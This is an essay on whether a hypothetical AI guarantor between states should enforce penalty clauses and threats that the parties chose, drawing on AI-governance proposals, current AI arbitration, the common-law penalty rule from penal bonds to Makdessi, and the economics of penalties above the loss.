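# Should an AI Guarantor Enforce Penalty Clauses and Threats That Parties Chose for Themselves?

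## What an AI guarantor would be asked to enforce

An AI guarantor is an outside AI system that enforces the terms the parties to an agreement have lodged with it, and that none of them can overpower. Nobody has built one as of December 2026. The idea comes from writers on the long-term effects of AI who want to know how rivals could keep agreements that no court can enforce. Companies and individuals can usually sue over a broken agreement, but a great power that breaks a treaty with another faces protests, sanctions and a worse reputation, all of which it may accept if it stands to gain enough.

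The designers of a guarantor would have to decide what it will enforce. Parties who choose their own sanctions sometimes choose enormous ones, and a party can use a reliable enforcer to back a demand as easily as a bargain. Common-law courts refuse to enforce some penalties in contracts. It is not obvious that an enforcer for parties without a court should do the same.

### The proposals

The most detailed recent case for AI enforcement between states is *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its main example is a bargain between the United States and China, made before either knows which will come out ahead after a period of very rapid AI progress. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a lead so large that it could take nearly everything, leaving the winner with 10,000 units of resources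 and the loser with 1. Suppose also that each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to it. Without a deal, each side's expected utility is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as from a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, so both should want to sign.

Once the uncertainty ends, the side that is ahead would give up 5,000 units by honouring the split, and the other side may no longer be able to make it do so. As Forethought points out, reputation and one-off sanctions count for little against a gain of that size. Anything that does hold the winner to the deal probably has to be able to hurt it very badly, so enforcing these deals is likely to involve large sanctions from the start.

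One of Forethought's two suggestions that rely on AI as the enforcer is "third-party commitment". The two powers would jointly build an impartial military, strong enough to deter either of them from defecting, and put it under the control of AI systems that must enforce the deal. No such world police force has ever been feasible, because any enforcer strong enough to be credible is also the thing most worth capturing. Forethought answers that the two sides would design the AI together and could, in principle, make its motives tamper-proof and easy to check.

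With "self-commitment devices", each side would give some authority to its own AI systems, without a common institution, and program them to retaliate against a breach, even though retaliation serves no purpose once deterrence has failed. The model is the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for launching a nuclear counterstrike with minimal human involvement, but an AI version could answer a small breach with a small response. A state could also install a system that would seriously damage the state itself if the state broke its word. Each side would have to inspect the other's device, and it may be hard to tell from outside what such a system would do. Only the jointly built enforcer is a guarantor in the full sense, since a state might still find a way to switch off its own device. Under both designs, someone has to decide in advance which sanctions the AI will carry out.

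Forethought is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not, and concedes that the people in charge may find the mechanisms too strange or untested. Past talks between the United States and China on AI give some evidence for that worry. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) reports that their one significant result was a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. The most literal kind of automatic retaliator, an AI that controls nuclear weapons, would conflict with that agreement.

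Other writers have given the AI a smaller job. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post of about 2020 that came out of the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers how AI systems that cannot read each other's intentions might still trust each other's commitments. They could pool resources to build an arbitrator far more capable than any of them. It would only verify that a party means to keep its commitments, not punish breaches, which could make it acceptable to parties who disagree about what the rules should be. Building it may take too many resources, since it would have to stay more capable than everyone it judges. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, places enforcement in the states' own AI agents, which would follow instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. If that worked, there would be fewer breaches to punish, at least among the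 acts that states leave to such agents. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents more generally to become producers and enforcers of law, as well as its subjects and users.

### What exists now

Several existing services do part of a guarantor's work. In escrow, a neutral party holds money and pays it out when the agreed condition is met. A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that does much the same with digital assets, and neither side can stop the payment once the program is running. Both can pay out only what the parties have already handed over. Forethought notes that escrow cannot hold wealth that nobody has yet, which rules it out for many of the deals Forethought has in mind. Common-law courts would not help much either, because they generally do not recognise the sale of income from a contract that does not yet exist.

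Automatic payment has not removed the need for judges. In July 2026 the American Arbitration Association, the largest provider of private dispute resolution, announced a panel of human arbitrators for disputes over smart contracts and transactions by autonomous software (*AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*, 2026). The association also supports the Legal Context Protocol, a standard for recording the terms on which AI agents buy and sell. The National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* explains that the protocol lets people verify afterwards what the terms were. The protocol does not settle whether anyone should enforce them.

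The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is the closest thing to an AI that rules on contracts. It began in the autumn of 2025 with construction disputes. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, it now also takes commercial cases between two parties who both opt in and argue on documents alone. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster, reaches a "preliminary decision" and drafts an award with brief reasons. The human may approve, edit or rewrite any of it, and signs the final version. The winner can then have a state or federal court enter judgment on the award.

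So the AI does not make the final decision and has no power to collect. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that it had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. According to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), the association considers the tool "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complicated facts. An accusation that a state has secretly broken a treaty would probably involve both.

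Courts have started to insist on human involvement in decisions. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award whose sole arbitrator had relied on an AI tool for his reasoning. The tool had invented every legal citation in the award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind. The court held that arbitrators may use AI, but only to assist them.

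A guarantor for states would do far more than today's AI arbitration does. It would establish facts that parties are hiding, decide whether a breach had occurred, and impose the sanction by its own means. AI arbitration now performs only the second of these tasks, under supervision and for parties who have already agreed to cooperate, and a court enforces the decision.

### North and South

A small invented case makes it easier to compare the things a guarantor might have to enforce. North and South are two states that agree to a limit on some activity that each finds useful and the other finds dangerous. A state that breaks the limit gains 20 and costs the other 30. If both break it, each ends up 10 worse off than if both had kept it, so both want the limit. But each gains 20 by breaking it, whatever the other does, and so neither can rely on the other's good sense. They turn to a guarantor,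 which can prove a breach half of the time. It receives four requests:

1. Whoever commits a proved breach pays the other 30.
2. Whoever commits a proved breach pays the other 60.
3. Whoever commits a proved breach pays the other 600.
4. North, acting alone, orders the guarantor to destroy an installation worth 50 to each side unless South cedes an island.

The sum in the first request equals the victim's loss. Contract lawyers call such a sum *liquidated damages*. The parties fix it in advance to cover the loss from a breach, so that they can avoid arguing about the amount later. A *penalty clause* makes the party in breach pay or lose much more than the other side's loss or legitimate interest. A payment of 600 for a loss of 30 looks like a clear example.

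The figure of 60 is harder to classify. It is *supracompensatory*, meaning that it exceeds the amount needed to make good the victim's loss, and a lawyer might suspect a penalty on that ground alone. But the parties have a sensible reason for choosing it. The guarantor proves only half of all breaches, so a state that breaks the limit under the first request expects to pay 15 and still gains 5. At 60, it expects to pay 30 and loses from the breach. Whether this kind of reason is good enough depends on the legal test for penalties and on how else a high figure affects the people who agree to it.

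Like the other three requests, North's order in the fourth creates a *commitment*, a binding and visible restriction on one's own future choices. Unlike them, it is also a *threat*, in the narrow sense of a commitment to harm another party if it does not comply, even though one would then prefer not to do the harm. If South keeps its island, North gains nothing by destroying the installation and loses 50. Without the guarantor, North would probably back down, and South can work this out. Lodging the order with the guarantor removes North's choice, which is the feature of threats that the economist Thomas Schelling made famous.

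A *warning* needs no such device, because it truthfully states that the speaker would have reason to respond harmfully anyway. If North tells South that it will pull out of a joint dam project after any breach, because it could no longer trust South to run the dam, South has good reason to believe it without a guarantor.

A *promise* is a commitment that the person it is made to can enforce or *release*, meaning cancel before it is carried out. Each state's commitment to pay for a breach is a promise. If South exceeds the limit through a clerical error and admits it at once, North can waive the payment. South cannot release North from its order to destroy the installation, although South would most like to see that order cancelled. North might keep the power to withdraw the order, but then South could refuse to comply and wait for North to do so.

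A rule that the guarantor enforces promises and refuses threats is too simple, as Forethought's self-commitment devices show. A machine that retaliates after retaliation has stopped making sense is a threat by the definition above, even when its only purpose is to uphold a limit that both sides signed. North's demand for the island has no agreement behind it. That difference matters morally, but the word "threat" applies to both.

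A trusted guarantor may also make it easier to issue credible threats. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that it is harder to commit to extortion than to cooperation, because the victim does not want to go through a demanding process that proves the threat is real. A simple doomsday machine avoids this problem, but it is too crude for complicated bargains. Once North and South have both verified that the guarantor does what it is told, however, North can use it to demand the island with little extra effort, because South has already checked it for the sake of the limit.

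### Two opening intuitions

Many people will first think that consenting parties should get what they signed. Forethought gives the general argument: a voluntary commitment improves the prospects of everyone who makes it, by their own judgment, and hurts nobody else. North and South know better than any outsider how much the limit matters to them. If neither means to break it, both may accept a penalty of 600 as added assurance because they don't expect to incur it. If the guarantor later cuts the penalty to an amount it finds reasonable, it is enforcing a contract they did not write, and the next pair of states will trust their own terms a little less. A real weakness in the argument from consent is that people may sign before they are wise enough to know what they are giving up. To address this, Forethought suggests that the parties might let a future AI model void a badly conceived deal,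 or that society might cap the share of future resources that anyone can stake.

The other intuition is that an enforcer is responsible for what it does. If the guarantor takes 600 from South or blows up an installation, the guarantor has done it, no matter who wrote the instruction. Human institutions seem to reflect this view in extreme cases. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* observes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill his hostages unless he gets what he wants, and expresses hope that a shared commitment system would include some minimal rule against aggression. A bailiff is arguably not responsible for every judgment he executes, but a judge has already reviewed the case. The guarantor would do both jobs, so nobody would review the terms unless it did.

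In the island case, the two intuitions mostly agree, because South never consented to North's order. They might conflict if both states had joined the guarantor on the understanding that it executes whatever any member lodges, because South would then have accepted the risk of being threatened in return for the power to threaten. They conflict more over the payment of 600. Both states knowingly agreed to it, but the guarantor may have to collect it from a government that gained 20 and caused 30 in harm.

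## How courts separate agreed damages from penalties

English courts have dealt with promises like the payment of 600 since the sixteenth century. Under what lawyers call the *penalty rule*, they now refuse to enforce the most extreme ones, even when both parties understood what they were signing. The leading authority is *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), in which the UK Supreme Court decided two unrelated disputes together, one over the sale of an advertising business and the other over a parking charge. The judges also reviewed the rule's history, which helps explain why English law refuses to enforce a penalty clause at all where other legal systems would reduce the penalty.

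### From bonds to public policy

In the sixteenth century, a person who wanted to be sure that someone would do a job could ask him for a penal bond, a sealed promise to pay a fixed sum unless he did the job. If he didn't do it, the holder of the bond could sue for the sum as a debt without proving any loss. The common-law courts enforced these bonds as written, even when the sum was far larger than the loss.

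The Court of Chancery applied a separate, more flexible body of rules called equity. Its judges believed the parties intended the bond only as security, so they stopped the holder from collecting the full sum if the debtor paid damages, interest and costs. In 1720 Lord Macclesfield justified this by saying that the holder still received all that he had "expected or desired". He added that Chancery would not help a debtor if the parties had never meant the sum as compensation.

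Two statutes brought similar relief into the common-law courts. Under an Act of 1696, the holder of a bond could have a common-law court assess his actual damages. He still won judgment for the whole bond, but he could not collect it once the debtor had paid the assessed amount. An Act of 1705 let the debtor defend himself by paying the actual loss into court, with interest and costs. Parliament framed both procedures as conveniences for people suing on bonds, but by the end of the eighteenth century judges treated them as compulsory, so a holder could recover only what he had lost.

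Bonds then went out of use, and contracts began to name a sum that would replace damages. Courts could not treat that sum as mere security for damages, so the old reasoning no longer applied. Nineteenth-century judges accepted that the parties meant what they had written and wanted to penalise a breach, but refused to enforce such penalties because they considered that aim contrary to public policy. This also changed the remedy, since a court that objects to the purpose of a clause has little reason to enforce part of it. In 1859 Baron Martin regretted that precedent kept him from holding people to their bargains, however unwise.

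### Torpedo boats and tyres

Two decisions of the House of Lords, then the highest court, set the terms of the argument for the next hundred years. In the Clydebank case of 1904, Scottish shipbuilders had promised the Spanish government four torpedo boats and agreed to a "penalty" of £500 for each week of delay. They delivered late. When Spain claimed the money, the builders argued that a warship has no value, and that if the boats had arrived on time the Americans would have sunk them in the war of 1898 along with much of the Spanish fleet. The judges rejected this argument. To prove Spain's real loss, a court would have had to examine the whole administration of its navy, which was a good reason to agree on a figure beforehand. It also did not matter that the contract called the sum a "penalty". Lord Robertson asked whether Spain had an interest to protect, and whether the sum was "palpably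 incommensurate" with it.

The Dunlop case, about ten years later, concerned a tyre manufacturer and a garage. The garage had agreed not to sell below Dunlop's list price, and to pay £5 for every tyre, cover or tube that it sold in breach of the agreement. Lord Dunedin offered four tests:

- A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant in comparison with the greatest loss that could conceivably follow from the breach.
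- A sum is a penalty if the breach consists only of not paying money, and the sum is larger than the amount owed.
- There is a presumption of a penalty, but no more than that, if the same sum is due for serious and trifling breaches alike.
- A sum can be a genuine estimate of the loss even though nobody could have estimated the loss precisely.

The £5 clause appeared to fail all but the last of these. Dunlop lost nothing directly when a garage sold a tube for a shilling too little. But the court upheld the clause, and Lord Atkinson reasoned that Dunlop had to look at its trade as a whole. If one garage undercut the list price, others would follow, and the damage to the distribution system could be large even though nobody could attribute a share of it to one tube.

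Later courts paid much more attention to Lord Dunedin's tests than to Lord Atkinson's reasoning. They tended to ask whether a sum was a "genuine pre-estimate of loss" or a deterrent, as though it had to be one or the other. Modern loan agreements did not fit this division well. In 1996 a judge upheld a clause that raised the interest rate after a default, because a borrower who has defaulted is a greater risk and lenders charge more for greater risk. The higher rate was not an estimate of loss, and it was hard to see as a punishment.

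### The legitimate interest test

In 2008 Talal El Makdessi and a partner sold a large stake in the biggest advertising group in the Middle East to Cavendish, a company in the WPP group. The price could reach $147.5 million, payable in instalments. Much of it was for goodwill, the value of the group's reputation and relationships. Because the clients' loyalty depended heavily on the two sellers, both promised not to compete with the group. Under clause 5.1, a seller who broke this promise lost the last two instalments, worth up to $44,181,600 to Makdessi. Under clause 5.6, Cavendish could also make him sell his remaining shares at a price that left out goodwill.

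Makdessi later admitted that he had kept helping a rival firm without pay. The advertising company settled its own claim against him for $500,000, but he stood to lose almost ninety times that amount under clause 5.1 alone. His lawyer also pointed out that the instalments rose with the group's profits, so a seller who had done little harm would forfeit more than one who had done a lot.

The other dispute was much smaller. Barry Beavis parked for two hours and 56 minutes in a retail car park that was free for two hours. ParkingEye, which ran the car park, demanded £85, or £50 if he paid within 14 days. It conceded that the overstay had cost it nothing. Its only income from the car park came from such charges, and it paid the landowner about £1,000 a week for the right to collect them.

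The UK Supreme Court upheld all three clauses. In the main judgment, Lords Neuberger and Sumption rejected the view that a clause must be either an estimate of loss or a deterrent. Under their test, a clause is a penalty if it imposes a detriment on the party in breach that is "out of all proportion" to any legitimate interest the other party has in performance. A party has no legitimate interest in punishing the other, but it may use a deterrent to protect its interest in performance. Where a clause only fixes damages, that interest will seldom go beyond compensation, and Lord Dunedin's tests will usually still be enough to decide whether the clause is a penalty.

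Cavendish's interest went well beyond compensation, because it had paid for the sellers' loyalty. Once it could no longer trust them, the business was worth less, but no court could say by how much. The two sides had negotiated for six months with excellent lawyers, and the judges thought them better placed to estimate the loss. Lord Hodge found the terms of the forced share sale harsh but not exorbitant.

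ParkingEye had an interest in keeping spaces free for the shops' customers and in funding a scheme that gave motorists two hours of free parking. The £85 charge was slightly more than a local authority would have charged, and large signs announced it. Six of the seven judges found for the company. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, Lord Toulson dissented because of consumer protection regulations. He did not think it reasonable to assume that motorists would have agreed to the charge if they had been able to negotiate.

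These results leave parties a lot of room to set high figures. The majority insisted that ParkingEye could not charge whatever it liked, but it is hard to tell from the two cases where the limit lies.

### How the rule operates

Courts judge a clause as of the day the parties signed it. They enforce a sum that was defensible then and refuse to enforce one that was extravagant, however much or little harm the breach later causes. This is because judges object to the kind of term the parties agreed to, which later events do not change.

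The penalty rule applies only to *secondary obligations*, meaning what a party owes because it has broken the contract, and not to *primary obligations*, meaning what the parties originally agreed to do or pay. English judges do not ask whether a bargain is fair, except in cases of fraud, duress and the like, and they regard the rule as a control on remedies alone. North's threat over the island would fall outside the rule because South has not promised the island and breaks no contract by keeping it.

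Drafters can use this distinction to avoid the penalty rule. Suppose a builder promises to finish by June and to pay £10,000 if he does not. That payment is a secondary obligation, and a court can strike it down. Suppose instead that he makes no promise about June, and the contract merely says that he will pay £10,000 if he finishes later. Finishing in July is then not a breach, so the payment is a conditional primary obligation and the penalty rule does not apply. North and South could try this by calling their payment of 600 a fee for permission to exceed the limit.

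Courts respond by looking at the substance of the arrangement, and may disregard the parties' own words if these conceal a punishment for breach. A court would probably be suspicious of North and South's fee, since neither state wants the other to buy permission. But substance can be hard to identify, and the judges in *Makdessi* disagreed about it. Lords Neuberger and Sumption treated both clauses as part of the price, and so as primary obligations. Lord Hodge, with Lord Clarke's agreement, considered the forced share sale a secondary obligation, because there would be "considerable scope for abuse" if every clause of that kind escaped the penalty rule. They all upheld it anyway, but the classification could have decided the case if the clause had been more extreme.

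A clause that fails the test is wholly unenforceable. The victim of the breach can claim only ordinary damages, which he has to prove, and the judge cannot enforce a reduced version of the clause. The Court of Appeal had done something like that in 1989, when it scaled down a clause that made the buyer of shares in a football club hand them back after missing an instalment, but the UK Supreme Court held that this was wrong. According to the law firm RPC's *A penalty shoot-out*, a clause that covers several obligations is entirely unenforceable if it is disproportionate to just one of them.

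The most important recent English case is *Houssein v London Credit*, which took three years and four judgments. The lender lent a family's company about £1.88 million for a year, secured on several properties, including the family home. It alleged that the company had broken a promise about who could occupy one of the properties, and demanded the money back. After a default, the interest rate rose from 1% to 4% a month, compounded monthly, which increases a debt by about 60% in a year.

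Fountain Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds decision on the enforceability of a default interest* (2026) reports that the trial judge found the rate to be a penalty in 2023, but the Court of Appeal overturned this in 2024 and sent the question back to him. In October 2025 he decided that the rate was not a penalty, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in July 2026. According to Charles Russell Speechlys' *Default interest in loan agreements*, the lender's legitimate interests included repayment, the truth of what the borrower had told it and the condition of the security. The borrower was relying on refinancing to repay the loan, which could easily fail, so an unusually high rate was not extortionate. Lord Justice Lewison added that a court should not ask whether the lender already had "adequate" protection, because that would revive the old search for an estimate of loss.

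*Houssein* confirms that commercial parties have wide latitude. It also gives some support to the complaint that the test is unpredictable, since the same judge reversed his answer on the same clause after the higher court corrected his approach. Courts elsewhere still use the test. In April 2026 the ADGM Courts (2026), which serve Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, applied it to a late payment fee in a commercial lease.

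### Other common-law countries

American law ties agreed damages more closely to the victim's loss. The usual statement of the rule is section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, and section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code has a similar rule for sales of goods. Under both, an agreed sum must be reasonable given the anticipated or actual loss and how hard the loss is to prove. An unreasonably large sum is an unenforceable penalty. Because actual loss counts, a court may enforce a sum that looked too high at signing if the breach turns out to be very costly. An English court would not take the actual loss into account. Under the Restatement's commentary, as in English law, courts should look past the form of a clause to find disguised penalties.

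Australia has widened the range of clauses that courts may examine. CommBar Matters' *The High Court on penalties* explains that in *Andrews* (2012), a dispute over bank fees, Australia's High Court decided that the rule against penalties is not confined to breaches of contract. A charge for overdrawing an account could be a penalty even if the customer had not promised not to overdraw. This makes it harder to escape the rule by careful drafting. The court also held that a penalty remains enforceable up to the amount of the victim's loss, which is close to how Chancery used to treat bonds. The UK Supreme Court declined to follow *Andrews* because modern contracts contain many payments that depend on some event, such as fees for repaying a loan early, and it did not want judges reviewing all of them.

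But Australian judges are not especially strict about the amounts. A later class action on behalf of about 43,000 customers of the same bank challenged late payment fees, among others. The High Court of Australia's *Paciocco v Australia and New Zealand Banking Group Limited* (2016) concerned fees of $35 and $20. Handling a late payment cost the bank about $3, but the bank argued that late payment could conceivably also lead to collection costs, provisions for bad debts and regulatory capital costs. A majority held that the fees were not penalties. According to Jones Day's *Late Payment Fees Not Penalties* (2016), the test is whether the sum is meant to secure performance and is out of all proportion to the bank's legitimate interests. This is nearly the same as the English test.

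Singapore has kept the older law. In the *Denka* case of December 2020, its Court of Appeal upheld the damages clauses in three electricity contracts because they were genuine pre-estimates of loss. It also held that the penalty rule applies only when there is a breach. CMS's *Singapore Court of Appeal rejects the Cavendish test for liquidated damages* (2021) reports that the court found the idea of a legitimate interest too general. The criticism is fair, because almost any party that writes a large sum into a contract can name some interest that the sum protects, and the judge then has no standard for weighing that interest. Under the Singapore test, the judge at least knows what to measure, though the test works poorly when the loss is real but impossible to price, as in *Dunlop* itself.

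### Systems that reduce penalties

Many European legal systems treat a penalty clause as valid in principle but let a judge reduce the penalty. France gave judges this power only in 1975, through legislation that reversed the effect of an 1866 decision by its highest civil court blocking such reductions. Under what is now article 1231-5 of the Civil Code, a judge may reduce a penalty that is "manifestly excessive" or raise one that is derisory, and the parties cannot contract out of this power.

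Section 343 of the German Civil Code allows a court to reduce a disproportionately high penalty to an appropriate amount. German law openly accepts deterrence as a purpose of penalty clauses. Under the Commercial Code, merchants cannot use section 343 to reduce a penalty they promised in the course of business. General rules on good faith and public morals still protect them in extreme cases, and courts can control standard-form terms.

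The UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international commercial contracts, combine the two ideas. Under article 7.4.13, the victim of a breach is entitled to the agreed sum whatever its actual harm, but a tribunal may reduce a "grossly excessive" sum to a reasonable one. The tribunal judges the sum against the harm the breach caused and the other circumstances, so it can consider facts that nobody knew at signing.

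English law and these other systems will often enforce moderately high sums, so they differ in practice mainly over extreme ones. If an English court refuses to enforce the clause, the victim can recover only the loss he proves, whereas a French or German court may reduce the penalty and still award him more than his loss.

### Why judges refuse

Judges have openly admitted that they don't know what the rule against penalties is for. Lord Eldon said in 1801 that he was "much embarrassed" in finding its principle. Sir George Jessel said in 1882 that he did not know the basis for it, and in 1966 Lord Justice Diplock declined to attempt an explanation where so many others had failed. Lords Neuberger and Sumption doubted that the courts would have invented the rule today, but they kept it.

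Their case for keeping the rule was partly institutional. The rule has existed for centuries, most Western legal systems have something similar, and neither the English nor the Scottish law commission had recommended abolition. They thought that if the rule is to go, judges are not the right people to remove it. A newly built guarantor would have no precedents to respect and no parliament to defer to, so this argument gives it no direct reason to follow the rule. The agreement among legal systems is still some evidence that unlimited penalties cause trouble and need some control, but it is not evidence for the English practice of striking out the whole clause.

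Courts follow that practice largely for reasons that may not apply to a guarantor. English judges will not rewrite a contract, and two Australian judges warned in 1986 that partial enforcement would require them to invent a new law of compensation. Parties who set up a guarantor could give it the power to reduce a sanction. English judges can also discard a clause because the law of damages replaces it. Two states with no common court have no such law unless they write one into their agreement, so if the guarantor discarded their only sanction, it might have nothing left to enforce.

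Judges also say that contracting parties may not punish each other, a rule Scottish judges had stated flatly by the mid-nineteenth century. The rule makes good sense within a country, because the state has criminal courts for punishment, with safeguards that a private contract lacks. North and South have no criminal court above them, so if they cannot agree on a punishment themselves, no one else will impose one.

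Even outside the courts, it is hard to justify imposing a large loss on someone when the loss protects nothing that the other party has a right to care about. The Chancery judges came close to this principle when they said that the holder of a bond already had what he wanted, and it is central to the legitimate interest test. An enforcer that collects the money itself has at least as much reason to accept the principle as a judge who signs an order. The difficulty is deciding which interests are legitimate. A court can take much of the answer from the surrounding law, although that law changes. Dunlop's interest in fixing the retail price of its tyres was acceptable in 1914, but the same clause would be unlawful now. A guarantor for states would have far less law to draw on.

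Another reason for the rule, which any enforcer would have to take seriously, is that it protects weaker parties. Lord Hodge gave the example of small suppliers who must accept whatever terms a large retail chain offers. But this does not explain the rule as it stands, because the rule also protects the rich. Lord Hodge did not want to exempt well-advised parties of equal bargaining power, since courts would then have to hear evidence about each party's bargaining power and the quality of its legal advice. That objection rests on the cost of trials, and it would be weaker for an enforcer that could easily establish these facts.

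However, the rule interferes with freedom of contract and makes agreements less certain, as the judges who kept it acknowledged. Economists add that a penalty larger than the loss can benefit both parties. English courts have responded with a strong initial presumption that negotiated contracts between well-advised equals are valid, which would help North and South.

### The three payments

The payment of 30 is an easy case because it equals the loss. It is a genuine pre-estimate under Lord Dunedin's tests, and a French or German judge would have no excess to reduce.

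Whether a court would enforce the payment of 60 depends on the test it applies. The greatest loss from one breach is 30, and a payment of twice that looks doubtful in Singapore or the United States, especially since the loss is known and easy to state. The states could argue that the guarantor proves only half of all breaches, so 60 covers one proved breach and one missed. Lord Atkinson's reasoning about Dunlop's trade as a whole gives this some support, but the argument stretches the idea of the loss caused by a breach. The payment of 60 is much easier to defend under the English test, because each state has a legitimate interest in the other's compliance, which a payment of 30 would not secure. In *Makdessi*, Lord Mance thought it relevant that secret competition would be difficult to detect. An English court would very probably enforce the 60. A French judge would probably not find it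 manifestly excessive, and German law accepts the deterrent purpose.

The payment of 600 is 20 times the loss. A breach gains the cheating state 20 and has an even chance of being proved, so any payment above 40 makes cheating unprofitable. A payment of 600 would be about right if the guarantor could prove only one breach in thirty. On the facts North and South agreed, most of the 600 protects no interest of either state, so the clause would probably fail. An English court would still listen with some sympathy if two well-advised states said that they had doubted the guarantor's abilities when they signed, or that they put a high value on certainty.

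The victim would recover its ordinary damages of 30, and only when the guarantor could prove the breach, so a state would gain by cheating, just as it does under the first request. The two states would have less deterrence after asking for 600 than if they had asked for 60.

A French judge could reduce the 600 to a figure that still deters, such as 60, but nothing in the Code would prevent a reduction to 30, which would remove the deterrent. If a tribunal extended the German rule for merchants to states, the whole 600 would normally be due. Reduction can also encourage excessive figures, because parties who expect a judge to trim them have little to lose by writing them. Parties to an English contract have a reason to be moderate because they risk losing the entire clause.

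## When a penalty above the loss helps both parties

People agree to a penalty before anyone has broken the contract, and whoever might have to pay it can ask for something in return, such as a higher price. If both sides understand the clause and still want it, it probably serves them both. Economists have tried to explain how, since a payment above the loss looks at first like a transfer from one side to the other.

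### Losses that a court cannot see

In 1885 a California court refused to enforce a clause in a widow's contract for an $18,788 marble monument for her husband's grave. The builder had agreed to pay $10 for every day he was late. The court accepted that finishing on time might have been a great comfort to her, but held that the payment was a penalty because she had suffered no loss that it could measure in money.

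Goetz and Scott (1977), in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle*, treat the case as a clear example of what is wrong with the penalty rule. Courts usually measure losses by market prices, which leave out "idiosyncratic" value, the extra worth a performance has to a particular person. American courts also award only losses that the evidence establishes with reasonable certainty, as Wang (2012) explains in *An Austrian Perspective on Liquidated Damages*, and they usually exclude distress because it is hard to measure. Someone who expects a loss of this kind may agree on a sum beforehand to protect himself, but the court then compares that sum with the loss it recognizes and finds it too large.

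A payment above the provable loss may therefore only compensate the victim in full. For North and South, the figure of 30 might leave out public fear, or damage that South could not prove without revealing where its defences are weak. If these losses came to another 30, South would need 60 for full compensation, even if the guarantor proved every breach.

Could the victim buy insurance instead? Goetz and Scott answer with the story of a basketball fan who hires a bus to take him and 24 others to a championship game. The usual price is $500. He would gladly pay $1,000 if the bus company promised him $10,000 for failing to get him there, which is what the game is worth to him. An insurer such as Lloyd's of London could offer the same cover. Its cost would be

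C = pR + T

where p is the probability that the bus fails, R is the payout and T is the cost of arranging the policy. The insurer has to take p as it finds it, but the bus company can reduce it. If the company owes only $1,000 in ordinary damages, cutting the chance of failure by one percentage point saves it $10. With another $10,000 at stake, the same cut saves it $110, so it will do maintenance that was not worth doing before. It can therefore offer the cover more cheaply than Lloyd's. The fan also cannot bribe the bus company to break down at the insurer's expense if the bus company is the insurer.

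The argument also applies well to states, because a government has more control over whether it breaks a treaty than a bus company has over whether its engines fail. An outside insurer would have almost no control over whether the government breaks the treaty.

### Breaches that nobody proves

A breaker who might escape detection pays less on average than the contract provides. Call the victim's loss L, the probability that the guarantor proves a breach q, and the payment for a proved breach P. The breaker then expects to pay q × P. To make it bear the whole loss on average, the parties should set q × P equal to L, which gives

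P = L ÷ q

or the loss divided by the probability of proof. With a loss of 30 and an even chance of proof, the payment is 60. This is the figure in North and South's second request, and it deters a breach that a payment of 30 would not. The victim receives 60 for half of all breaches and nothing for the others, which averages out at its actual loss. So the payment is supracompensatory in each proved case but not over the whole run of breaches.

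A smaller payment would deter a state that gains exactly 20, because the payment only has to exceed the gain divided by the probability of proof.

| Share of breaches proved | Payment that charges the full loss of 30 | Payment that just cancels a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 33 | 22 |
| 1 in 2 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 in 10 | 300 | 200 |
| 1 in 20 | 600 | 400 |
| 1 in 30 | 900 | 600 |

Parties seldom know in advance how much one of them would gain from a breach, so it is usually safer to base the penalty on the loss the breach would cause. A state that expects to compensate the other side for all the harm it does will break the limit only if it gains more than the other side loses.

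Edlin and Schwartz, in *Optimal Penalties in Contracts*, accept that there is good reason for a penalty when a court often cannot tell whether the seller caused a buyer's bad result. Sellers will breach too often unless they pay extra in the cases where a court can trace the result to them.

The formula assumes that the guarantor never convicts an innocent state and that the breaker can pay. If North can put up only 100, its average payment per breach will be less than the loss unless the guarantor proves at least three breaches in ten. The probability of proof may also fall as the payment rises. Suppose North can spend money on concealment to cut the chance of proof from one half to one quarter. This saves North 15 on average if the payment is 60 and 150 if it is 600, so North will pay for much more elaborate concealment at the higher payment.

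A flat payment of 60 also discourages confession, since a state that admits a breach pays 60 and one that hides it expects to pay 30. Under the formula, the payment for an admitted breach should equal only the loss, because proof is certain. If the parties set the payment for a prompt admission slightly below 30, a state can expect to pay less by admitting a breach than by hiding it.

### Partners who need to prove themselves

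A party with a long record of keeping its word may not need to offer a penalty to be believed, but a newcomer or an old enemy might. Judge Posner gives the classic statement of this argument in an American appeal judgment, *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co* (1985). Carborundum wanted a warehouse company, Lake River, to bag an abrasive powder, and insisted that it install a new $89,000 bagging system. In return, Lake River made Carborundum guarantee payment for 22,500 tons, whether or not it shipped that much. Posner reasoned that the guarantee made Carborundum's promise more credible by showing that it was willing to pay in full even if it shipped nothing. Some worthwhile contracts might never be made without such assurances. He still held the clause to be a penalty, because he was bound by Illinois law.

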